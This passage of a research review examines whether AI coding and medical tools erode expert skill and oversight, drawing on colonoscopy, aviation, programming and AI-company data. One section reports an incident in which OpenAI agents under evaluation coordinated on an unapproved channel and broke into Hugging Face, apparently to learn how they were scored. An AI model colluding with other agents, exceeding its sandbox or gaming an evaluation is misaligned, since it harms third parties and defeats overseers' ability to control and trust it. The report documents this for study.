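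### Experts who move into a new domain

The Trio experiment is still the best evidence on experts doing unfamiliar work. Anthropic calls its participants mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. People who coded without AI had higher average scores at every level of experience, although the least experienced group had only four people. General programming experience did not seem to prevent people from learning less about a new library when an AI helped them.

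An expert on wheel sensors who moves to radar would probably have some protection of another kind, because years of braking work have taught her to ask what happens on ice, whichever sensor is involved. She can put that question to an agent. But she wouldn't know details specific to radar, such as which readings mean that it has lost the road surface. Without an agent, she would probably learn these by running into problems, but an agent would now solve those problems before she saw them.

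Experts also have the most reason to delegate in this situation. In METR's first trial, developers found AI most useful on unfamiliar work, where they also had the most left to learn. Whether delegating is a mistake depends on how long they will need the knowledge. Not learning a library matters little if an engineer uses it once, for a routine step with a good test, but it matters much more if she will approve changes to the radar software for the next ten years.

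Telling people that they will be tested may not be enough to change how they work. Oertel and colleagues cite memory experiments in which people remembered less after relying on an external aid, but hardly any less if they knew a memory test was coming. The developers learning Trio knew about the quiz, and those who used AI still did worse on it. They had also been told to hurry, as engineers with a release date often are, and nobody has separated the effects of AI and hurrying.

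A manager would have trouble seeing the gap in work done with AI. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's results with AI were systematically better than their later results on their own. If a team judges newcomers to the radar project by the code they deliver with an agent, it cannot tell who has learned how the radar behaves. A short debugging exercise without the agent would be a better test, especially if it included faults specific to the radar.

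## Field studies of skill after automation became routine

Most evidence on whether professionals lose an established skill comes from studies that tested doctors and airline pilots without their tools after months or years of use. Some of these studies also include records of what the same people could do before they started using the tools.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tracked this rate at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

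The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Once the centres had the AI system, the date determined whether it was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations without AI, 795 from the three months or so before the system arrived and 648 from the three months after.

Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors missed an adenoma in about 39 of the 648 later patients that they would have found a few months earlier.

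But the earlier and later patients may have differed. The detection rate is the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, and nobody knows how many patients actually had one. If fewer of the later patients did, the rate would fall even if the doctors missed no more than before. The study randomised which days used AI, but not which patients came before or after AI was introduced, and it had no comparison centre that worked without AI over the same winter. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore explain the result.

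### Workload, patients, chance and effort

Workload is one possible explanation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may find less. However, these figures leave out screening examinations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see people on the waiting list for diagnosis, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. Tiredness also did not seem to affect unaided detection in a Montreal hospital. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* reports that doctors without AI found adenomas in 39.4% of their first three examinations of the day and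 40.9% of later ones. With AI, the rate dropped from 49.9% to 39.9%.

The waiting list makes it more likely that the two groups of patients differed. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, but was also slightly younger, and younger people have them less often. The odds of finding an adenoma were 30% lower in the later group, and 31% lower after adjusting for sex and age. But researchers can adjust only for what the records contain, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, calls differences between the patients a major concern and thinks some probably remain after the adjustment.

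Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred studies. But the fall was very uneven. The rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre and from 21.7% to 20.9% at another. Without the first centre, the overall fall is 4.5 points and the confidence interval includes zero. The two centres with the highest initial rates declined most. The best doctors could have had the most skill to lose, or these centres could have had unusually high rates in the autumn and then returned to normal, a possibility Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

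The doctors may also have kept their skill but used it less. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests that the doctors changed their habits. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less actively when the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while AI was on. Doctors do most of their looking while withdrawing the camera, so withdrawal times might have shown whether they searched less, but the study has no data on this. Patients are no better off if the cause is habit, but a habit should be easier to restore than a skill.

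In the same three months, doctors with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had achieved without it. Since trials usually find that AI raises the rate, something probably lowered detection both with and without AI. Less careful examination or a change in patients could explain this.

Detection of the most dangerous growths did not decline. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are small, and the interval for advanced adenomas includes changes of about half in either direction. In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention from what the tool does reliably to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The study did not measure those other parts. In their reply, Budzyń,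 Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Norway and Japan

Two other studies did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues) studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years.

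| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53 |
| When they worked without AI | On some days, with AI on others | After AI was gone | In some rooms, with AI in others |
| What counted as a find | Adenoma or cancer | Polyp of 5 mm or more | Adenoma |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9%, then 36.3% | Did not decline |

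The experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, although the two studies' intervals overlap. The inexperienced doctors appeared to improve, but the improvement disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination.

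Both results could be correct. If the Polish doctors mainly overlooked small growths, a count that excludes growths under 5 mm would miss much of the change. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid little attention to it and kept looking for themselves. Pedersen and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the decline occurs while doctors switch between working with and without AI, and fades once they no longer have AI.

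The Japanese doctors did alternate between working with and without AI, and those with high initial detection rates kept improving without it. But three years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The two groups of patients also differed, even though Okumura and colleagues had matched them on recorded characteristics. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. *Reply to Henry and East* attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. If the groups differed in how many cancers they had, they may have differed in how many adenomas they had too.

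Together, these studies suggest that a few months of working with AI is unlikely to cause a large, lasting loss of skill. They do not rule out a temporary decline when AI help is intermittent, as it is for many engineers whose agent reviews most changes but is sometimes down or does not cover a particular piece of hardware.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers removed the automation in stages. Without the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows how to steer, pilots had to control the aircraft from the basic instruments. Without the flight computer, they had to track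 their position and decide what came next. The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail.

| Task without the automation | Significant errors or failures |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Hold the assigned altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Hold the assigned speed during arrival | 7 of 48 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
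| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Work out that an altimeter is faulty | 3 of 16 |
| Work out that a heading indicator is faulty | 7 of 16 |

The pilots mostly kept their hand-flying skills, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. They had more trouble reasoning about the flight, and only one completed the navigation test without a significant error. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

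Pilots who noticed a problem often failed to handle it correctly. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Five of them never checked the other altimeters, which were working. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings in their regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

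The contrast between hand control and reasoning is less clear than it appears in the table. When pilots abandoned a landing with the autopilot off and the flight director on, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets. Casner and colleagues also tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the losses from what pilots had learned in their early training. Earlier research makes that inference more credible. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review of skill retention in general, which also found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

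Casner and colleagues also asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following along while the computer navigates may preserve navigation skill. But the study had only 16 pilots and did not experiment on attention, so it could equally be that weaker navigators find it harder to follow along.

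### Recent practice counts for more than long experience

Manual flying skills also suffer if pilots fly too little. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had 57 pilots land by hand in a simulator. Seven of 27 long-haul captains strayed beyond the limits for a licence test, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had about 15,000 flight hours each and the first officers about 3,400, but the captains had averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. The airline scheduled the pilots, nearly all chosen at random, so skilled pilots being keener to take part is unlikely to explain the result. Age might explain it, because the captains were 20 years older on average.

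A larstudy by Haslbeck and Hoermann, *Flying the Needles* (2016), separates the two explanations better. It tested 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type predicted accuracy best, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice mattered significantly more than total flying experience or time since flight school. Pilots were not randomly assigned to fleets, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

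These results are consistent with Casner's if manual flying skill declines without disappearing. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from the ideal path, while Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation.

Engineers have almost no manual skills to retain, since even writing code is mostly reasoning. Reviewing a braking change resembles the tasks that pilots found hardest, because the reviewer has to keep track of what the car is doing, notice that two sources of information disagree and work out which is wrong. In the braking example, all four wheel sensors read zero on ice while an acceleration sensor may show that the car is still moving. A reviewer who finds this odd but approves the change anyway has made the same kind of error as the pilots who followed the faulty altimeter. Engineers can take longer than pilots and look things up, which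 should help once they have noticed a problem. If the aviation pattern carries over, though, even a reviewer with twenty years of experience will be prone to such errors after two years without diagnosing a fault unaided.

### Competitive programmers

The largest field study of programming skill, *When the Scaffold Stays On*, covers people who are still developing that skill. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Some of them also qualified for the International Olympiad in Informatics or the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

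Yao inferred AI use from practice records, which did not show it directly. Someone who prompts an assistant and submits its code should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick debugging retries. Among users who had not appeared in the two supervised contests, those who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain.

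Users who had qualified showed no clear slowdown. Among those who entered in the AI era, the ones who shifted more towards the pattern before the collegiate contest were on teams that scored higher there without AI, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that the open site includes both people who substitute AI for practice and people who add it to their practice, and that mainly the second group passed the supervised qualifying rounds.

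The data cannot confirm this. Programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve, so among strong programmers the pattern may partly reflect skill. Practice had begun to change across several years of new users, with no sudden shift when GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT appeared. Codeforces ratings also come from contests where nobody enforces a ban on AI, so they could hide a loss of unaided skill. The study is therefore weak evidence about how AI affects practice.

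### Where skill held or grew

Yao cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) of customer-support workers whose AI assistant raised productivity most among novices and less skilled staff. During outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They may have learned good answers to common questions by seeing them repeatedly. But this comparison measures only speed, so it does not show whether workers could tell when the assistant was wrong.

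Professional Go players improved at choosing moves, a skill closer to judgement. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed humans, the players made better moves and tried more moves that nobody had played before. Some of this improvement may come from memorized openings, and a program's grades favour people who play like a program. In chess, training with computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, according to research by Gaessler and Piezunka that Yao cites. Most of the gains went to weaker players, and those at world-champion level did not improve.

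Feedback is the clearest difference between these games and colonoscopy. After a game, a program can in effect explain a mistake by showing which move was wrong, what would have been better and how play might have continued. The Polish system only drew a box around a suspected growth. On days without AI, doctors got no feedback on what they had just missed, so a decline in attention could go uncorrected. An engineer quickly learns about the mistyped timer because a test fails, but may never learn about the ice problem unless there is an accident.

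Go and chess players also have to compete without the program, so they have a strong reason to turn its advice into their own knowledge. But unaided work alone does not seem to be enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate on those examinations fell. If that decline was real, regular work without the tool did not prevent it. A match differs from such work because the player prepares for it and soon finds out how well it went.

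Experience does not consistently predict who benefits from AI and who loses skill. In chess and customer support, weaker performers benefited most, while the Polish decline occurred among veterans. But Yao reports that in a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues (2026), among those who had used AI, only the senior lawyers outperformed the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of their results were either good or poor than in the control group. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Senior lawyers may have learned more because they could judge a draft and see why it was better than their own. If so, experience helps when people examine what the AI produces, but protects them less when they wait for it to point something out.

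### Senior engineers

None of these field studies measured whether senior engineers can still catch errors without AI. Gan and Gan, who reviewed the evidence in September 2026, name only medicine and aviation as professions where unaided performance weakened under routine automation, and add that no study has isolated the cause. Yao's study is the closest in subject, but its programmers were solving contest problems and most were still learning.

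The patent lawyers and a group of accountants do the work most like that of engineers, since they also check documents at a desk and usually have time to think. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied on an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The senior lawyers came out ahead, but after only three months. Engineers who began handing most of their coding to agents in 2025 are still much closer to the lawyers' three months than to the accountants' ten years, so even a careful test of them today could miss a loss that takes a decade to appear.

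## Records from projects and companies that use AI heavily

Software projects keep detailed records of their work. Version-control systems store every change with its author and date, review tools record how long each change waited for approval and what the reviewers asked for, and release logs list the changes that a team had to undo. These records cover months of real work with deadlines and colleagues, which most of the experiments lacked. But they don't measure what an engineer could do without AI, and none of the field studies tested senior engineers that way either. The records also include only the errors that somebody noticed.

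Suppose reviewers caught 8 of the 10 faults in a team's code last year, and this year they catch 5. If AI has cut the number of faults to 6, the reviewers are about as good as before, but if there are still 10, they now miss half. The review log looks the same in both cases, so the team finds out which is true only when the missed faults cause trouble.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used such records to study Cursor, the editor that most developers in METR's first trial used. Projects can store instructions for Cursor in a file next to their code. The researchers searched the code-hosting site GitHub for these files and treated the date of a project's first one as the date it adopted Cursor. They kept the 806 projects with at least 10 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, which removed most toy projects. They compared these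 with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but used the same programming languages and had been similarly active before adoption.

They then used difference-in-differences, which estimates Cursor's effect by subtracting the change in the comparison projects from the change in the projects that adopted it. This works if both groups would have developed in parallel without Cursor. The researchers found no sign that the groups were diverging before adoption.

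| Monthly measure | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6% | No |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Complexity of the code | +41.6% | Yes |

The rise in output came in a short burst. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have and made 55% more commits. After the second month, neither gain was statistically significant, but the additional warnings and complexity remained. (The paper's discussion gives 25% for complexity, which does not match the 41.6% in its results.)

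The complexity score adds up how hard the code is to follow across the whole project, so it tends to rise as a project grows. In a second model that accounted for size and pace, adopting Cursor still raised complexity by 9% but had no significant effect on warnings. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from having more code, and people writing equally fast by hand might have produced as many.

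He and colleagues also found that complexity and warnings slow later work. But they estimate that complexity would have to rise about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the gain in output. They suspect many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions.

The lasting complexity matters more for error-catching than the lost speed, because reviewers can miss more in code that is harder to follow. But the study did not count faults that reached users, and a checker's warning is often a false alarm. The typical project also had only three contributors and may have had little formal review. A carmaker that requires approval for every change might have stopped some of the complicated code, but its reviewers would have had more work.

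### Written instructions for agents

One developer in METR's first trial struggled to convey to the model what they knew about an old project. Teams can now put some of that knowledge in a file that the agent reads each time it runs. For example, the braking team could write that a wheel-speed reading of zero means the wheel isn't turning, and that no function may treat it as proof that the car has stopped.

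*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether projects with files containing coding standards, rules for the AI or similar guidance fare better after adopting agents. It reanalysed 509 open-source projects, 273 of which had such files. The main comparison covers projects where an agent was the first AI tool to leave visible traces.

| Change after adopting agents | Without written instructions | With written instructions |
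|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Checker warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Commits | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Projects with instructions had about half as large a rise in complexity, and a larger rise in output of new code, as projects without them. But the two complexity estimates are imprecise. If they are independent and instructions made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

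The projects with instructions were also better known and busier, with a median of 389 pull requests compared with 87, so they may have had stricter reviewers to begin with. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues classified projects by the files each one had in November 2025, and teams may have added some of those files after the agents arrived. The researchers reasonably call their findings hypothesis-generating.

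Instructions can also go out of date. In a separate sample of company projects, teams never changed 74% of these files after first saving them. If the braking team added a radar that measures true speed, an agent following an old file might still work from the wheel sensors alone. Keeping the file correct takes a lot of judgement, and someone has to remember that the file exists.

### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

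The gain in output lasted longer at Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* covers the company's rollout of two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, from January 5 to April 29, 2026. Engineers there already had AI in their code editors, so the study measures what the agents added to those tools.

The researchers estimated how many pull requests engineers who used either agent in the first week would have merged without it, based on colleagues who never used one. The engineers merged 24% more than that estimate (95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers reran the analysis with a false start date in October 2025, they found no effect, as they should have.

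Newer tools may explain why this gain lasted when the one from Cursor faded, and so may differences between the people studied. Engineers who try a new tool in its first week are probably more enthusiastic than average, and open-source volunteers can drop a tool more easily than employees whose managers and colleagues all use it. Engineers at Microsoft were far more likely to try Copilot CLI if people around them already used it.

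The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five or more. Heavier use may not have caused the higher output, because an engineer with many small changes to make may use the agent more often that week. The gain appeared about twice as large with Copilot CLI as with Claude Code, and the researchers suggest that engineers may have used the two tools for different tasks. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their work.

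The study did not measure quality. A reviewer normally has to accept a pull request before it is merged, so the number merged would also rise if reviewers became less strict.

### More work for reviewers

Someone has to review the additional changes. If a team merges 50 changes a week and spends 25 hours reviewing them, each gets an average of 30 minutes. With 24% more changes, the team must spend another six hours on review or cut the average to about 24 minutes. If the changes also become harder to follow, as they did in the Cursor projects, each may need more than 30 minutes. That would fit Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents.

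The burden may fall on the people whose attention is most valuable. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite research by Xu and colleagues, who found that AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards and that experienced core developers did a disproportionate share of the maintenance. In the braking example, the engineer most likely to think of ice might be busy reworking generated code.

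Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 in OpenAI's public repository for its coding agent Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long each would take an experienced engineer to reproduce without AI. By these rough estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' working days produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. A colleague who reviews the output of such a day in an afternoon has about four hours to check roughly three working days' worth of work.

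### OpenAI's task records

Engineers at AI companies are among the heaviest users of agents, and they build systems that need oversight, so their mistakes can spread beyond the company. OpenAI estimated a 46% success rate for two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, but the rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code that serves models. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimated success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

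Agents also succeeded in only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An engineer who accepts a faulty test environment may miss the problems it was meant to find, which can make a dangerous model look harmless.

An overall success rate can change with the mix of tasks, even if the agents stay the same. If agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks, their overall rate is 50% with an equal mix and 65% with three monitoring tasks for every coding task. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could bias the rate in either direction. If researchers now give agents harder work, the rate understates how much the agents have improved.

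People may also have more failures to catch even as the success rate rises. iXBT reports that daily agent time per researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days, and that more than a tenth of researchers ran at least 16 agents at once. If a researcher went from handing over 10 tasks at a 23% success rate to 100 tasks at 46%, the number of failures would rise from about 8 to 54. Failures such as a plausible analysis of the wrong data are also harder to notice than a crashed run.

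In September OpenAI reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. This rate would fall if agents made fewer mistakes, but it would also fall if people stopped checking closely.

The Free Press Journal also reports that OpenAI's researchers now post less in an internal channel for asking colleagues for help, and that one team ended its staffed support sessions. OpenAI thinks agents have taken over much of this debugging. That probably saves a lot of time, but the colleagues who used to answer lose regular practice at diagnosing unfamiliar faults. Nobody has measured whether they have become worse at it.

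### A break-in by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR could only infer their motive, which seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

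OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot" and says its safety work grew faster after it responded to the incident. California blames inadequate safeguards and has sued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Calling the incident a warning does not concede that claim. Even if California is right, inadequate safeguards would not show that the engineers were weak, because a team can leave a channel open between 1,200 agents even if every engineer on it would have recognized the danger on seeing the messages.

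### Google's code and its rollbacks

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and a reported 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Both figures can be true because an agent can write most of the lines in a change while an engineer redirects the agent halfway through or rewrites the important part.

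DeepMind also said in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited faster development partly to AI systems that help build their successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He said human oversight would remain essential. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements, while the November one was an interview remark. The pace may have changed in between, however.

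Google has also released a figure that is closer to defects. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that rollbacks, in which developers restore an earlier version after a bug or other problem, had fallen by a third, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Pichai concluded that people were writing better code with AI. He may well be right, and the fall is the best sign in any of these records that quality can hold up under heavy AI use, but better automatic tests could also explain it. Developers also roll back code only after somebody notices a fault, so the figure would not include an error like the one in the braking requirement, which might go unnoticed until a driver brakes on ice.

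Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the data from OpenAI and Google show agents doing much worse in real work than benchmarks suggest. One reason is that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can score. Those are mostly routine steps, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that an agent can take over the steps where engineers most need judgement.

### Eight times the code at Anthropic

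Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, METR researcher Kwa estimated how much more research this could represent. The estimate is a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

The simplest version of the model treats a researcher's output as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. If researchers spent a share β of their time coding before AI, and AI multiplies the code they produce by M but does not help with the rest, output grows by a factor of M^β. With M = 8, that factor is 8^0.5, or about 2.8, if coding took half their time, and about 1.9 if it took only 30%.

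Kwa then considers reasons why the new code may be worth less:

- **Easier code.** AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- **Longer code.** In METR's first trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. If AI code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and output rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1.
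- **Barely useful code.** People now build things they would never have written by hand. At METR these include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.

Kwa's central guess is that researchers produce about 2.5 times as much. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, so research overall speeds up less than individual researchers do. A formula that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt converts a 2.8-fold gain per researcher into an overall research speedup of about 1.8 times.

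In the model's simplest form, researchers still spend half their time on coding and half on everything else, but they produce eight times as much code. If they also spend the same amount of time as before reading code to check it, each line gets an eighth of the attention it used to. An engineer who once needed half an hour a day to read colleagues' changes would need four hours to read the new volume at the same pace. Kwa mentions that researchers might no longer have time to read any code, which could make the reading take even longer.

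Automated tests and AI reviewers can take over some of this reading, and much low-stakes code may not need it. Anthropic said in April that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". This is consistent with OpenAI's experience that agents do best on work with a clear method. Anthropic's statement doesn't establish whether the researchers' own judgement is improving, holding steady or getting worse.

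### A disavowed claim about expert judgement

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a widely cited paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, seemed to answer this question favorably using company records. It described more than 1,000 materials scientists at an unnamed American company and reported that an AI tool raised discoveries of new materials by 44%. It also reported that the best scientists gained most because they could tell promising suggestions from poor ones.

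In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal. The 44% figure and the claim about top scientists are therefore not evidence, although older articles still repeat them. Readers could not check the company's records because they did not know which company it was. AI companies publish figures under their own names, but outsiders still cannot check much of the underlying data. Kwa notes that Anthropic's internal data could at least partly show how much its additional code is worth, and that the company has not published how it estimates its overall speed-up.

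## What engineers say about their own skill and checking

Company records show what engineers merged, but researchers have to ask engineers how carefully they read it and whether they feel their judgement getting worse. Engineers can describe which checks they do and which they skip, but they are less reliable on how AI changes their performance. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and missing more errors is probably harder to notice than working more slowly.

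### Faster work and more valuable work

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. More than a third were academics or PhD students, and the rest included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR asked separately about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful AI had made their work to them, their team or their leadership). The two can differ because people with AI take on tasks they would never have done by hand. Suppose someone spends 10% of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week, the speed gain is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 times, although the website may be worth very little.

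The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When asked about different dates in the same wording, respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR doubts that the gains are this large. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so respondents may have had unusual views. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers but did not. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, though they may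 also have overcorrected. Developers in that trial, which was under way in March 2025, felt a gain similar to the one survey respondents remember from that month.

People can also judge the value of their work only by what they know at the time. An engineer who delivers the three-second brake hold in a week instead of a month will consider it valuable work until somebody considers how it works on ice. The survey asked how people review AI's work, but METR did not analyse those answers.

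### What Anthropic's engineers hand over

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and were 50% more productive with it, up from 20%. They estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude.

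Even so, more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points, so this group may include people who could fully delegate nothing. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether a fully delegated task still needs a quick check.

The engineers mostly delegated work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring, and said they kept high-level design for themselves. But session records suggest that they were already delegating more, including some design work. Design and planning rose from 1.0% of Claude Code use in February to 9.9% in August. The average length of the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2 actions.

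Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it. One engineer worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely on important tasks than about losing the ability to do tasks alone. A security engineer said that Claude had once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only someone with experience would have recognized the problem.

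Anthropic's employees had a reason to exaggerate the benefits, because the company sells Claude and their answers were not anonymous. Their worries are more likely to be sincere, since they had less reason to exaggerate those. But people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part, and nobody tested whether the engineers' skills had declined.

### How experienced developers review an agent's work

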